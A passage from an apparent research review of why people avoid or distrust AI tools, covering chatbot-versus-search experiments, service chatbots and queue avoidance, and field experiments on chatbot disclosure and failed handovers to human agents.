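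Eighty-two people opened an ordinary website (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked its answers under certain conditions, such as when one sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with another AI, but many people were probably less selective about checking than they thought.

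People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the warm chatbot did not change where people looked, but it about doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = .03). The difference across all answers was not significant.

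Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. People who consulted more AI sources got more answers right, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used extra AI sources than on their other questions. Their advantage may therefore come from differences between people rather than from the extra sources.

### What the trust figures mean

Trust in chatbots was the only one of eight predictors with a detectable link to all three things people could do: message the chatbot, open another AI source or open an ordinary website. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model for each. The one for ordinary websites has the form

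log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + personal tendency − 2.72 × trust + other terms

where p is the probability that a given person opens a website for a given question. The personal tendency is a separate number for each participant, which allows for the fact that some people check everything and others nothing. The model measures trust in standard deviations, each a little over one point on the seven-point scale. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio.

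| Behaviour | Coefficient for trust | Odds ratio for people with the same personal tendency | Rough odds ratio averaged over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaged the chatbot | +0.99 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Opened another AI source | −1.18 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| Opened an ordinary website | −2.72 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

If two people have the same personal tendency to open websites, but one trusts chatbots more by one standard deviation, an odds ratio of 0.07 means that the more trusting person's odds of opening a website are about a fifteenth of the other's. If the less trusting person has a 50% chance of opening one, the more trusting person has a 6% chance. However, few participants had a chance close to 50%. If the less trusting person has a 99% chance, the more trusting person still has a chance of about 87%.

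The last column uses a standard approximation to average over these people. The average participant opened an ordinary website for about 55% of the questions. By this approximation, someone one standard deviation more trusting would do so for about 35%. The difference is large, but far smaller than a reader might expect from a ratio of 0.07.

The negative link between trust and website visits is also only a correlation. Yazan and colleagues call the predictor "prior trust" and conclude that people's existing attitudes determine whether they verify, but they measured trust after the six questions. By then every participant had received three wrong answers, and those who had looked them up were more likely to know they were wrong. People who noticed the errors probably rated chatbots as less reliable, which alone could produce the negative link even if trust had no influence on who checked.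 One participant gave the chatbots' mistakes in the task as a reason for not trusting them.

Part of the rating must reflect earlier attitudes, because people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). But the researchers left frequency of use out of the models because it overlapped with trust and with knowledge of chatbots, so the trust coefficient may partly measure habit. In the German experiment, where people rated chatbots before they received a task, trust added nothing once the model included prior use. A better test would measure trust days in advance, or vary it by randomly showing some people a good record for the chatbot and others a bad one.

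People who avoid chatbots are almost absent from this sample. Of the 199 participants, 104 used chatbots at least once a day and only one had never used them. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to having to install the extension.

### Chat or filters on a ticket site

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) tested the choice between a chatbot and a search engine using a catalogue of about 4,000 New York events from Ticketmaster. They asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend. Participants then chose between a ticket to that event and cash at a series of amounts up to $50. The amount at which someone switched to cash shows how much they valued the event. Participants had good reason to answer honestly, because one in 20 received what they had picked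 at one randomly drawn amount.

One group had drop-down filters and a keyword box, as on most ticket sites. A second group had only a chat window. The third had the filters and a chat box in place of the keyword box. The chat could recommend only events in the catalogue.

In the group with both filters and chat, 51% used only the filters and 49% typed something to the AI. Among those with an ordinary keyword box, 45% never typed in it either, and with groups of about 100, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. The 51% may therefore not reflect avoidance of AI in particular. Many people looking for an event seem content to click through menus, whether the text box offers AI chat or keyword search.

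| | Filters and keywords | Chat only | Filters and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 156 | 102 |
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Event categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |

People with only the chat took longer and were less satisfied than people with only the filters or with both tools. They also valued their events less than people with both tools did (p = .024), but the difference from people with only the filters was not significant. Adding chat to the filters made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes.

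The chat did the most harm to people with no particular event in mind. They valued their choice about $16 less with chat alone than with filters, while people looking for a specific artist or team did about as well with any version. Without a menu, browsers had to guess what the catalogue contained, and one asked for food events when there were none. Chat users also spent 37% of their time typing and waiting, against 3% for people with filters and keywords, and more often chose one of the first ten events on the list (63% against 49%). Allu and Kagan note that these habits may not have lowered the value of the events people chose, because some may have stopped early after seeing that the list had nothing better.

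Results did not differ significantly between three AI models, from the older GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4. But the models only wrote the replies, and the same retrieval system chose the events for all three. A newer model that picked the events itself, or asked about the user's tastes, might do better.

In the group with both tools, people who ignored the chat did no worse. They valued their events at $30.9 on average, against $29.2 for those who combined filters with typing. Someone who can find a concert with two clicks has little reason to describe it to a chatbot. Because the AI did no better than the filters, ignoring it is closer to non-use than to avoidance, and it is not algorithm aversion.

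### Switching AI answers off

Search engines now place AI answers above their results whether or not users ask for them. A person may want these answers removed and still be happy to use a chatbot for other things. On 19 May 2026 Google announced a redesign that answers questions at the top of the page. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that users cannot turn it off, so researchers cannot use Google's records to measure how many people would turn it off if they could.

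Clicks are a poor measure of whether people avoid AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked where members of a browsing panel went after a Google results page. People very rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries. But click data can't distinguish someone who skips the summary and clicks on an ordinary result from someone who reads the summary and then clicks on one to learn more.

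A more direct measure is the number of visits to a separate search page run by DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that promotes itself on privacy. According to its help pages, the page turns off all AI features and filters out as much AI-generated content as possible. MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, visits to the page reached three times their earlier level on 28 May, nine days after Google's announcement, and then kept climbing. The timing suggests that the redesign caused at least part of the rise.

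The size of a tripling in visits depends on the starting point. DuckDuckGo's *Press Center* lists 3 billion searches a month. If the page had gone from one million visits a month to three million, the extra visits would equal less than 0.1% of those searches, compared with nearly 7% if it had gone from 100 million to 300 million.

The number of visits to DuckDuckGo's no-AI page also doesn't show how many people use it. DuckDuckGo does not track its users and has to estimate how many it has in the European Union from surveys of how often people search. PC Gamer's *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* (2026) reports that, during the same surge, the company was promoting browser extensions that make the no-AI page the default. Suppose 100 people visit the page once a day, and 20 of them install the extension and now make 11 searches a day there. Daily visits rise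 from 100 to 300 with no new visitors. The count also misses people who turn off the AI features in DuckDuckGo's ordinary settings.

A count of visits also cannot show why people came. Search Engine Journal's *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (2026) calls the rise "a direct reaction to users not having a choice". That was probably true of some visitors, but others may have cared about privacy or been curious after reading about the page in the news. By June, some may have come because Google suggested it. *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes an AI Overview that recommended the page to people searching for phrases such as "no AI". DuckDuckGo also runs Duck.ai, a service for chatting with ChatGPT, Claude and other models, so people who switch to DuckDuckGo are not necessarily avoiding AI. A survey of visitors could separate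 these motives, as could a trial in which a search engine let a random sample of its users turn off AI features.

Yazan and colleagues accidentally observed the opposite behaviour. In a pilot for their experiment, the search button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, which has no AI summaries, and participants abandoned it for Google. They may not have noticed that the summaries were missing, and the pilot took place before Google's redesign. Their habit of using Google mattered more than whether the results included an AI answer.

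## Why people queue for a person instead of using a service chatbot

In customer service, avoiding a chatbot often means waiting in a queue. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, let people choose between a chatbot immediately and a person after a wait, then had them go through with some of their choices. People chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they only wanted to save time. But most of this reluctance appeared even when the screen didn't mention a chatbot. People mainly disliked starting with a service that might fail and pass them on to another.

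The study first appeared as *AI Chatbots in Customer Service* (2022) in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The journal Manufacturing & Service Operations Management has since published it as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*. The published abstract has the same main findings but no numbers, so the ones here come from the preprint.

### What customers remembered

Kagan and colleagues first surveyed 400 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, about half in June 2022 and half in July 2023. They asked each person about a recent contact with either a company's chatbot or a live agent (a human employee, by phone or live chat), chosen at random. Of the 400, 347 could recall such a contact from the past year.

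Chatbots were quicker to reach than agents but solved fewer requests. About three-quarters of chatbot users got through within a minute, compared with between a quarter and a third of people who spoke to an agent. Chatbots solved 34% of requests in the 2022 survey and 42% in 2023, while agents solved 79% and 87%. When a chatbot failed, the customer often had to start again. In 2022, 23% of chatbot users were transferred to an agent and another 30% had to call a different number.

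These rates do not show how chatbots and agents would perform on the same requests. People may take harder problems to an agent, which would make chatbots look better than they are. They may also remember failures more easily than quick successes, which could make chatbots look worse. Most chatbot users said the company had not offered them a choice (73% in 2022 and 61% in 2023), so some probably wanted a person from the start.

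In 2023 the researchers also asked people whether they generally preferred live agents or chatbots, and why. Of 202 respondents, 142 preferred live agents, 110 of them because agents can handle more complicated requests. Only 32 preferred agents because they like interacting with a human, while 25 preferred chatbots because they don't. Another 35 preferred chatbots because they are faster to reach. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that many customers avoid service chatbots because they expect the chatbots to fail.

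### The choice as a sum

If a chatbot often fails, avoiding it may save time. Kagan and colleagues wrote the choice as two sums. A customer who goes straight to an agent waits in a queue and then gets help, which in this model always solves the problem:

time with the agent = queue + service

A customer who starts with the chatbot doesn't queue, but has to queue for an agent if the chatbot fails. If p is the chance that the chatbot succeeds, then

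average time with the chatbot = chatbot's time + (1 − p) × (second queue + second service)

If every stage lasts 20 seconds, the agent takes 40 seconds. The chatbot takes 20 seconds if it works and 60 if it doesn't, so its average time depends on how often it works.

| Chance that the chatbot succeeds | Average time with the chatbot | Time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
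| 0.50 | 20 + 0.50 × 40 = 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 0.75 | 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds | 40 seconds |

If the queue and the agent's service take the same time on both routes, the chatbot saves time on average only when its own stage takes less than p × (queue + service). Here it must succeed more than half the time. A chatbot that solved 34% or 42% of requests, as in the survey, would take 46 or 43 seconds on average, longer than going straight to the agent. Avoiding it would be sensible, but an experiment that ignored its failure rate would wrongly count this as algorithm aversion.

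### Thirty-three choices between a queue and a chatbot

The main experiment had 597 participants, again Americans on Prolific, after the researchers removed 174 who failed comprehension or consistency checks. Participants first tried both services, including a chatbot that succeeded and one that failed. They then made 33 choices between the agent and the chatbot, in three lists of 11. The agent always took 40 seconds. Each list changed one feature of the chatbot route and held the others fixed.

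| What changed down the list | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chatbot succeeds | 25% | 75% |
| Time spent with the chatbot | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Queue for an agent if the chatbot fails | 40 seconds | none |

Each list had 11 choices between the chatbot and the agent. The chatbot was 10 seconds slower on average in the first choice and improved by two seconds relative to the agent with each choice, so it was 10 seconds faster in the last. People who cared only about average time would choose the agent in the first five choices and the chatbot in the last five. The two are equally fast in the sixth, so if these people split evenly on ties, they would choose the chatbot an average of 5.5 times out of 11. About half of the participants saw the same lists with every time doubled.

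Afterwards the computer picked one choice at random from each of the three lists, and participants had to sit through all three before being paid. Their pay was fixed, so a slower service took more of their time without changing what they earned.

The participants had no real problem to solve, and the "chatbot" was not an AI. In each stage they watched a progress bar fill and pressed keys when prompted. This let the researchers control the waiting times exactly and remove the chatbot by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of the experiment.

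| Version | What participants saw | What might put them off the chatbot route |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, no labels (207 people) | Two unnamed services, one of which always had a first stage, a queue and a second stage | Being passed on |
| Uncertain, no labels (183 people) | Two unnamed services, one of which might end after its first stage | Being passed on, and not knowing how long it would take |
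| Uncertain, with labels (207 people) | The same as the uncertain version, but with the services called "live agent" and "chatbot" | Both of these, and the chatbot itself |

A gatekeeper is a first point of contact that handles what it can and refers the rest, such as a hotel receptionist or a nurse who sees patients before the doctor. Kagan and colleagues use the term gatekeeper aversion for transfer aversion and risk aversion together. Transfer aversion is a dislike of services that hand people over from one stage to the next. Risk aversion, in this setting, is a preference for a wait of known length over an uncertain one with the same average.

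### Most of the reluctance was about the process

People avoided the service with a handover even when it had no label and no uncertainty. On average, they chose it 4.47 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when waits were long, both well below half. The preprint lists these averages next to "Channel A", the name for the agent's route, but this must be a misprint for Channel B. If people had chosen the agent that rarely, it would mean they liked being passed on, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

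The difference is about one choice in 11. Each step down the list corresponded to two seconds when waits were short and four when they were long, so participants behaved roughly as if a handover added two seconds to a 40-second service or five seconds to an 80-second one. Their dislike of handovers was small but consistent.

Adding uncertainty made people choose the chatbot's route even less often. The regression coefficient for removing uncertainty was 2.13, an odds ratio of about 8. Like the trust figures in the search experiment, this ratio makes the effect look larger than it is across everyone. The researchers report that doubling the waits, which had a coefficient of 0.82, lowered uptake by 4.4 percentage points. If the same ratio of points to coefficient applies, uncertainty lowered uptake by about 11 points, close to the roughly 10-point drop from the handover.

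The design does not cleanly separate the two effects. The handover always happened in the certain version, but in the uncertain version it happened only when the first stage failed, which was half the time in most of the choices. Transfer aversion should therefore have put people off less in the uncertain version, so the gap between the two versions probably understates how much they disliked uncertainty.

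Other research also finds that people will pay to avoid uncertain waits. *Chasing Tails* (2026) reports experiments in which participants had a real stake in their choices. They valued avoiding an extra minute of average waiting at about $0.10. They valued avoiding an extra minute of standard deviation, a measure of how far waits typically fall from the average, at about $0.05. A chatbot that takes either 20 or 60 seconds with equal probability has a standard deviation of 20 seconds. At these prices, that uncertainty is as bad as 10 more seconds of waiting, which is the most time that any chatbot in the 40-second lists saved.

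Not every choice below the 5.5 benchmark is a mistake. The benchmark assumes that a minute of waiting is equally unpleasant whenever it comes and that only the average wait matters. *Experienced and Prospective Wait in Queues*, a study of 1,163 people and 31 kinds of queue, found that the burden of finishing a wait was not proportional to its length. Someone who finds a 60-second wait more than three times as bad as a 20-second one can reasonably avoid gambling on the chatbot, even if it would save a few seconds on average.

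### What the chatbot label added

Before the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues tested whether people preferred a human agent to a chatbot that performed exactly as well. In one test, 113 people spent 20 seconds with each and then chose one for another 40 seconds. Almost exactly half of them, 56, chose the agent. In another test, 100 people chose between two services that each had a 50% chance of failing and passing them on to an agent. The services differed only in whether the first stage was labelled as a chatbot or a person, and 49 people chose the one labelled as a person.

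These tests are so small that they could easily have missed a preference for people of five or six percentage points. With 113 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the agent runs from about 40% to 59%.

In the main experiment, adding the labels had almost no effect on uptake of the chatbot when waits were short, but lowered it when waits were long. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion when more is at stake. Across the individual choices, the labels lowered uptake by between 0 and 10 points.

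The evidence for this amplifying effect is weak. Kagan and colleagues tested only for a fall in uptake, because they had predicted one, and got p = .046. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would give about .09, above the usual cut-off of .05. The margins of error on the coefficients for short and long waits (−0.05 and −1.12) are also so wide that the difference between them could be chance (p is about .2). The experiment shows clearly that the label mattered less than the process, but it does not show that the label matters only when waits are long.

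People who had used chatbots outside the experiment chose the chatbot's route 13% to 26% more often than people who never had. This fits the German experiment, in which prior users were much less likely to abandon the Perplexity task. Here too, prior users may differ in other ways, such as minding uncertain waits less. If so, they should also choose the uncertain service more often when it isn't labelled a chatbot. If they have instead come to like chatbots, they should differ from others mainly when the label is there.

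### Three remedies

Kagan and colleagues then tested two cheap ways of getting more people to choose the chatbot. They compared 427 new participants with the 207 who had seen the labels in the first experiment. Because they recruited the new groups separately, any difference could be partly due to who signed up.

One remedy was to state the average total time for each service next to the choice. When waits were long, this raised chatbot uptake by up to 20 percentage points, and uptake was no longer lower than when waits were short. When waits were short, it made no significant difference.

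Participants could already have worked out these averages from the numbers they had. If they had avoided the chatbot only because they disliked handovers and uncertainty, seeing the averages should have changed little, so some of them had probably overestimated how long the chatbot would take. But a single average may also have drawn attention away from the bad outcome, since a chatbot that averages 80 seconds could take 40 seconds or 120. A company that published only the average would get more people to use its chatbot, but some of them would wait longer than they expected.

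The other remedy was for the chatbot to admit when it could not help. The chatbot in the first experiment already did this, and the researchers compared it with a new version that always offered a solution, right or wrong. When waits were short, uptake was five to ten points higher for the chatbot that admitted when it could not help, across the choices in which the chatbot was faster on average. When waits were long, there was no detectable difference. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how a service behaves when waits are short and to how long it takes when waits are long, but they did not test this explanation.

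A third remedy, giving customers priority in the queue if the chatbot fails them, comes from a calculation. Participants did choose the chatbot more often as the queue after a failure got shorter. To estimate what this would be worth to a company, the researchers fitted a model in which each second has a cost to the customer:

cost of the agent = a × queue + b × service

cost of the chatbot = c × chatbot's time + (1 − p) × [d + β × (a × second queue + b × second service)]

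The parameters a, b and c measure how unpleasant a second is in the queue, with the agent and with the chatbot, respectively. The penalty d applies only when the chatbot fails after offering a wrong solution, and β allows time to feel worse after a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that every second is equally unpleasant, β is 1.5 and the chatbot never offers a wrong solution, so d does not apply. With 20-second stages and an even chance of success, the chatbot route would feel like 20 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 40 = 50 seconds, although it takes 40 on average.

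The researchers then simulated a service centre with moderately heavy traffic. Customers whom the chatbot had failed to help waited 10% less for an agent than those who had gone straight to the queue. Because more people tried the chatbot, the company needed fewer staff to keep the same average wait, and staffing costs fell by 11.5% to 14.7%. Combining all three remedies saved up to 19.7%, with the largest saving when the chatbot succeeded half the time. The savings were small when queues were very short, because almost everyone went to the agent anyway, and when queues were very long, because people were already choosing the chatbot to avoid the wait.

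These savings depend on real customers behaving like the participants, and the remedies may have been cut or shortened during peer review. The published abstract does not mention them and instead describes an illustrative case of how a company that overlooks customers' reluctance can misjudge its spending on technology and staff. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* also does not cite the studies of transparency in services by Ryan Buell and colleagues that the preprint drew on.

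### A real person at the other end

In the first two experiments, the "live agent" was as artificial as the chatbot. Kagan and colleagues then ran a third experiment, with 177 new participants and only short waits, in which they made the difference between the agent and the chatbot more noticeable in two ways.

For 91 participants, a research assistant who did not know the hypotheses played the agent in a live chat. The assistant greeted the participant, asked for their issue type, replied "Got it. Advancing you" and started the progress bar. The share of participants who chose the chatbot was about 7 percentage points lower than among people in the first experiment who saw only labels.

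This is the study's best evidence of a preference for people as such. The assistants followed a script and gave no help beyond what the progress bar provided. Their greetings also added time to the stated wait for everyone who chose the agent, but for those who chose the chatbot only if it failed. A participant who wanted to finish quickly therefore had a little more reason than before to choose the chatbot, yet fewer people did. Some may have welcomed a brief chat with a stranger during a dull online task, and a customer with a billing error might not feel the same way.

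The other 86 participants held down a button while the agent served them, but still pressed keys at intervals for the chatbot. Uptake of the chatbot fell by about 10 points. The researchers meant holding the button to feel more like dealing with a human, but a separate check only partly supports this. When people knew that the two tasks represented an agent and a chatbot, 50% said that holding the button felt more like a live agent, against 16% for pressing keys. Without that context, the figures were 31% and 27%, and 42% said that holding the button felt more like a chatbot. Some participants may have preferred holding one button to responding to prompts.

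Kagan and colleagues conclude that experiments which only change the labels can underestimate algorithm aversion. That weakens another of their conclusions, that once chatbots performed as well as agents, people would use them about as often as expected from the time saved. This second conclusion is based on tests in which equal performance produced an even split, but nobody in those tests dealt with a real person.

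### From seconds to minutes

Real service takes much longer than the service in these experiments. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, and human agents handled most of them. In the short version of Kagan's experiment, an agent's service took 20 seconds.

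Longer times matter because the stages don't all lengthen in proportion. Suppose a customer waits four minutes for an agent and then talks for eight, while a chatbot takes three minutes and solves 40% of problems. Trying the chatbot first takes 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.2 minutes on average, compared with 12 for the agent. A chatbot with the same success rate wasted time on average when each stage took 20 seconds, but here it is worth trying. The gamble is still unattractive to someone who dislikes uncertainty, because six customers in ten lose three minutes while the other four save nine.

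People in the experiment were less willing to use the chatbot when the researchers doubled the times for both the chatbot and the agent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the much longer waits of real service would put off even more people. On a busy day, a company's queue for an agent grows while its chatbot stays as quick as before, which makes the chatbot more attractive. In the researchers' simulation, customers turn to the chatbot when queues are very long.

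The stakes were also tiny. Participants in *Chasing Tails* valued their time at $0.10 a minute, so choosing the slower service cost them at most about two cents with short waits and three with long ones. Each choice also had only a one in 11 chance of being the one they would sit through. People can act on a mild dislike of handovers when so little is at stake, but they might not if it meant losing a lunch break. However, avoidance increased when waits went from short to long, so there is no sign that people would have given up the preference if it had cost them slightly more.

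The model's assumption that an agent always succeeds makes the chatbot look worse than it is. On Taobao, 43% of customers contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days. If an agent solves a problem only 80% of the time, close to the rate in Kagan's survey, and customers repeat the whole process until someone solves it, getting a solution from an agent takes 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 seconds on average instead of 40. The chatbot then breaks even when 20 + (1 − p) × 50 = 50, where p is its success rate, so it needs to succeed 40% of the time instead of 50%. Real customers who avoid chatbots may be giving up more time than the experiment implies.

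Participants also knew the exact chance that the chatbot would succeed, which no company tells its customers. Customers have to guess from experience, and for many that means experience with menu-driven chatbots like those in the 2022 survey, where one respondent said a chatbot "sent me in circles".

Better chatbots should reduce gatekeeper aversion because they fail less often, which means fewer handovers and less uncertainty. If each stage takes 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds 90% of the time, its average time falls to 24 seconds and the standard deviation falls from 20 seconds to 12. But customers will only discover the improvement if they try the chatbot again, and in a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would do so after a bad experience.

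## How customers react to disclosed and failing chatbots

Other researchers have run experiments on real customers during ordinary business, whereas Kagan's participants had no bill to dispute or company to be annoyed with. The field experiments cover two events that a progress bar can't reproduce: learning that the voice on the line is a machine, and reaching a person after the company's chatbot has failed.

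### Loan calls from a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, reported the best-known of these experiments. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia received a phone call from either a chatbot or a human worker, assigned at random. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, the customers had good credit and had repaid 11 of the 12 monthly instalments on a loan, and the caller offered them a renewal on special terms that expired after 24 hours. The company had trained the chatbot on recordings from its call centre, and 97% of customers did not notice that it was a machine.

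| Caller | When the customer learned it was a machine | Purchases, compared with the undisclosed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth of the sales staff | Does not apply | About a quarter |
| Best fifth of the sales staff | Does not apply | About the same |
| Chatbot | Never | The baseline |
| Chatbot | At the start of the call | About a fifth (79.7% lower) |
| Chatbot | At the end of the conversation | Lower than when told after deciding |
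| Chatbot | After deciding whether to renew | Almost the same |

When the chatbot disclosed early that it was a machine, it sold about as badly as the company's weakest staff. For every 10 sales the undisclosed chatbot made, the disclosed one made about two from the same number of calls. More than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, but if the rest had been as willing to buy as before, the chatbot would still have made four or five sales. Hang-ups therefore explain much of the loss, but at most about 70% of it, and the people who stayed on the line must also have been harder to persuade. Luo and colleagues found that they were curt and thought the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same software.

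This striking result is weaker evidence that people avoid AI services than its fame suggests, because the customers had not asked for help. Someone who doesn't want another loan has no reason to talk to the chatbot and loses nothing by hanging up. An automated voice selling credit may also sound like a scam. None of the human callers opened with a comparably off-putting statement, such as admitting to being a trainee, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop any off-putting opening would have caused.

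The calls were also highly structured and took place years before ChatGPT, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. Customers who already used AI apps reacted less badly. Leeuwis reports that they bought more when the chatbot identified itself at the start, whereas the abstract of *Frontiers* claims only that experience reduced the drop. The researchers did not assign this experience at random, so these customers, like the prior users in the German experiment, may have differed in other ways.

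Luo and colleagues suggest disclosing late, which protects sales because customers don't learn that they are dealing with a chatbot until they have decided. The European Union no longer allows this. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to tell people by the first contact that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

### Later tests of disclosure

A second field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a call from a chatbot dispatcher. The drivers used YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. When the dispatcher identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond.

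The researchers also added filler words and interjections to some versions of the chatbot. These raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' stated intention to accept an order by 10.1%. The additions still helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. Xu and colleagues suggest that these words build trust, and found that drivers told the more human-sounding chatbot more about themselves.

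The fall from 80% to 11% is poor evidence that people have become more accepting of machines. The 80% figure measures purchases, while the 11% figure measures responses from drivers, who may lose work if they hang up on a dispatcher. The software was probably not much newer, since the journal's reference number for the paper indicates that Xu and colleagues submitted it in 2022.

No published field experiment seems to have repeated the loan calls with a current model. The closest recent test is about politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment from late July 2026 in which people in Britain discussed one of 60 policy proposals with GPT-5.6, which argued for the proposal over two to six turns. Only the notice on the survey page varied between participants. Those who read that the chatbot would try to persuade them were persuaded less, but as the section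 on the German experiment noted, almost nobody left after reading the warning. These were paid volunteers, though, so they had more reason to stay than a customer on the phone, who can hang up.

Sales figures from online shops show no general rejection of AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on millions of users of a cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service, and sales rose in most of them, by up to 16.3%. But some of these, such as advertising and tools for sellers, involve no conversation with the customer. The experiments also tested the effect of adding AI, not the effect of announcing it.

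### A bot as a sign of cost-cutting

Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, found that people rated an identical service worse when a bot provided it. They propose that this is because customers think the company has automated to save money at their expense.

The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes six experiments in the field and the laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned people to deal with a person or a bot, in places such as coffee shops and in online exchanges with hotel booking agents and phone companies, then asked how satisfied they were and what they thought of the firm. In some cases, the researchers told participants that the chatbot was a person. This is a useful check because when the software behaves the same way for everyone, a lower rating has to come from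 what people believe about it.

Customers no longer rated the bot below the person when the company passed on some of its savings as a discount, and they rated it above the person when it was much faster and answered every question. Both results fit the explanation, since each change gives customers a share of the gains from automation. The discount is stronger evidence because it leaves the service itself unchanged, although paying less may simply have put customers in a better mood.

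This helps explain why people divided almost evenly when Kagan and colleagues offered them a chatbot and a human agent who performed equally well. No company in those tests would save on wages by using the chatbot, so participants had no cost-cutting to resent.

Castelo and colleagues mainly measured ratings rather than avoidance. The closest they came to measuring avoidance was a questionnaire, in which people said they were less willing to buy from the company again or recommend it. The bots have also changed. In 2023 Castelo called many of those then in use "honestly pretty crappy". *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023), an article for managers, recommended large language models as a way to offer faster service. If a modern bot is plainly quicker and better than the call centre, the penalty should shrink or reverse. The suspicion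 of cost-cutting would then hurt companies mainly where their bots are mediocre.

### After the bot has failed

Gatekeeper aversion puts people off a chatbot before they try it. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School also studied customers whom a chatbot had already failed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises their experiment, which covered 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 online chats.

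The AI in this study suggested replies to human agents, who decided whether to send them, so by this stage the customer was always talking to a person. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company, which sells weekly meal deliveries, gave agents access to the tool on different dates, starting in January 2021 and reaching all of them by the end of November. The researchers compared agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

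Agents with the tool replied 22% faster, and their customers' messages became more positive over the course of a chat. The main estimate of this improvement is 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. Two other ways of accounting for the different dates on which agents got the tool give 0.42 and 0.28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Those dates seem to have been assigned almost at random. Agents who worked only on chat got the tool about 29 days earlier than those who also worked on other channels, but with so few agents that gap could be chance.

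Fast replies did not help everyone. Many customers had started with a chatbot, and some had reached a person only after it failed to understand them. When the human agent replied very quickly, these customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Longer delays improved their mood. Castelo's customers rewarded a bot for being fast, but that bot had answered all their questions.

The evidence for the effect of the delay is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the tool, because the company randomised who received the suggestions but let agents decide how quickly to reply. Agents who took longer may have been reading the failed exchange and writing a better answer. A firm could test the effect of the delay itself by adding a random delay after a handover.

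The human agents seemed to become warier too. After a chat in which the bot had failed to understand the customer, they copied a slightly smaller share of the AI's suggestions word for word, about 1.8 percentage points less. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the agents had lost confidence in the AI or guessed that the customer did not want more machine-written replies.

A more recent experiment let the AI talk to customers directly. The Taobao chats that Wang and colleagues analysed, mentioned earlier, came from this trial. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that it ran for 17 days in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on suitable chats and handle the rest themselves, while 345 handled all their chats as before. Fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the AI. Service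 on those chats became faster, but customers did not rate it more highly.

In one study, an algorithm flagged chats that were going wrong so that a worker could take over. When the AI had received a request it couldn't handle, the worker was able to fix the problem and maintain the quality of the chat. When the algorithm had detected frustration or scepticism in the customer, the outcome was usually bad. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says this is because angry customers are hard to win back, and workers who know this make less effort.

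The second comparison doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because customers who become frustrated probably have worse problems to begin with, and some would have been just as angry with a person from the start. But both studies suggest that a failed chatbot can affect how customers respond to the human who replaces it. If so, a company that measures only how many chats its bot resolves will underestimate the harm caused by the bot's failures.

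### The company's bot or someone else's

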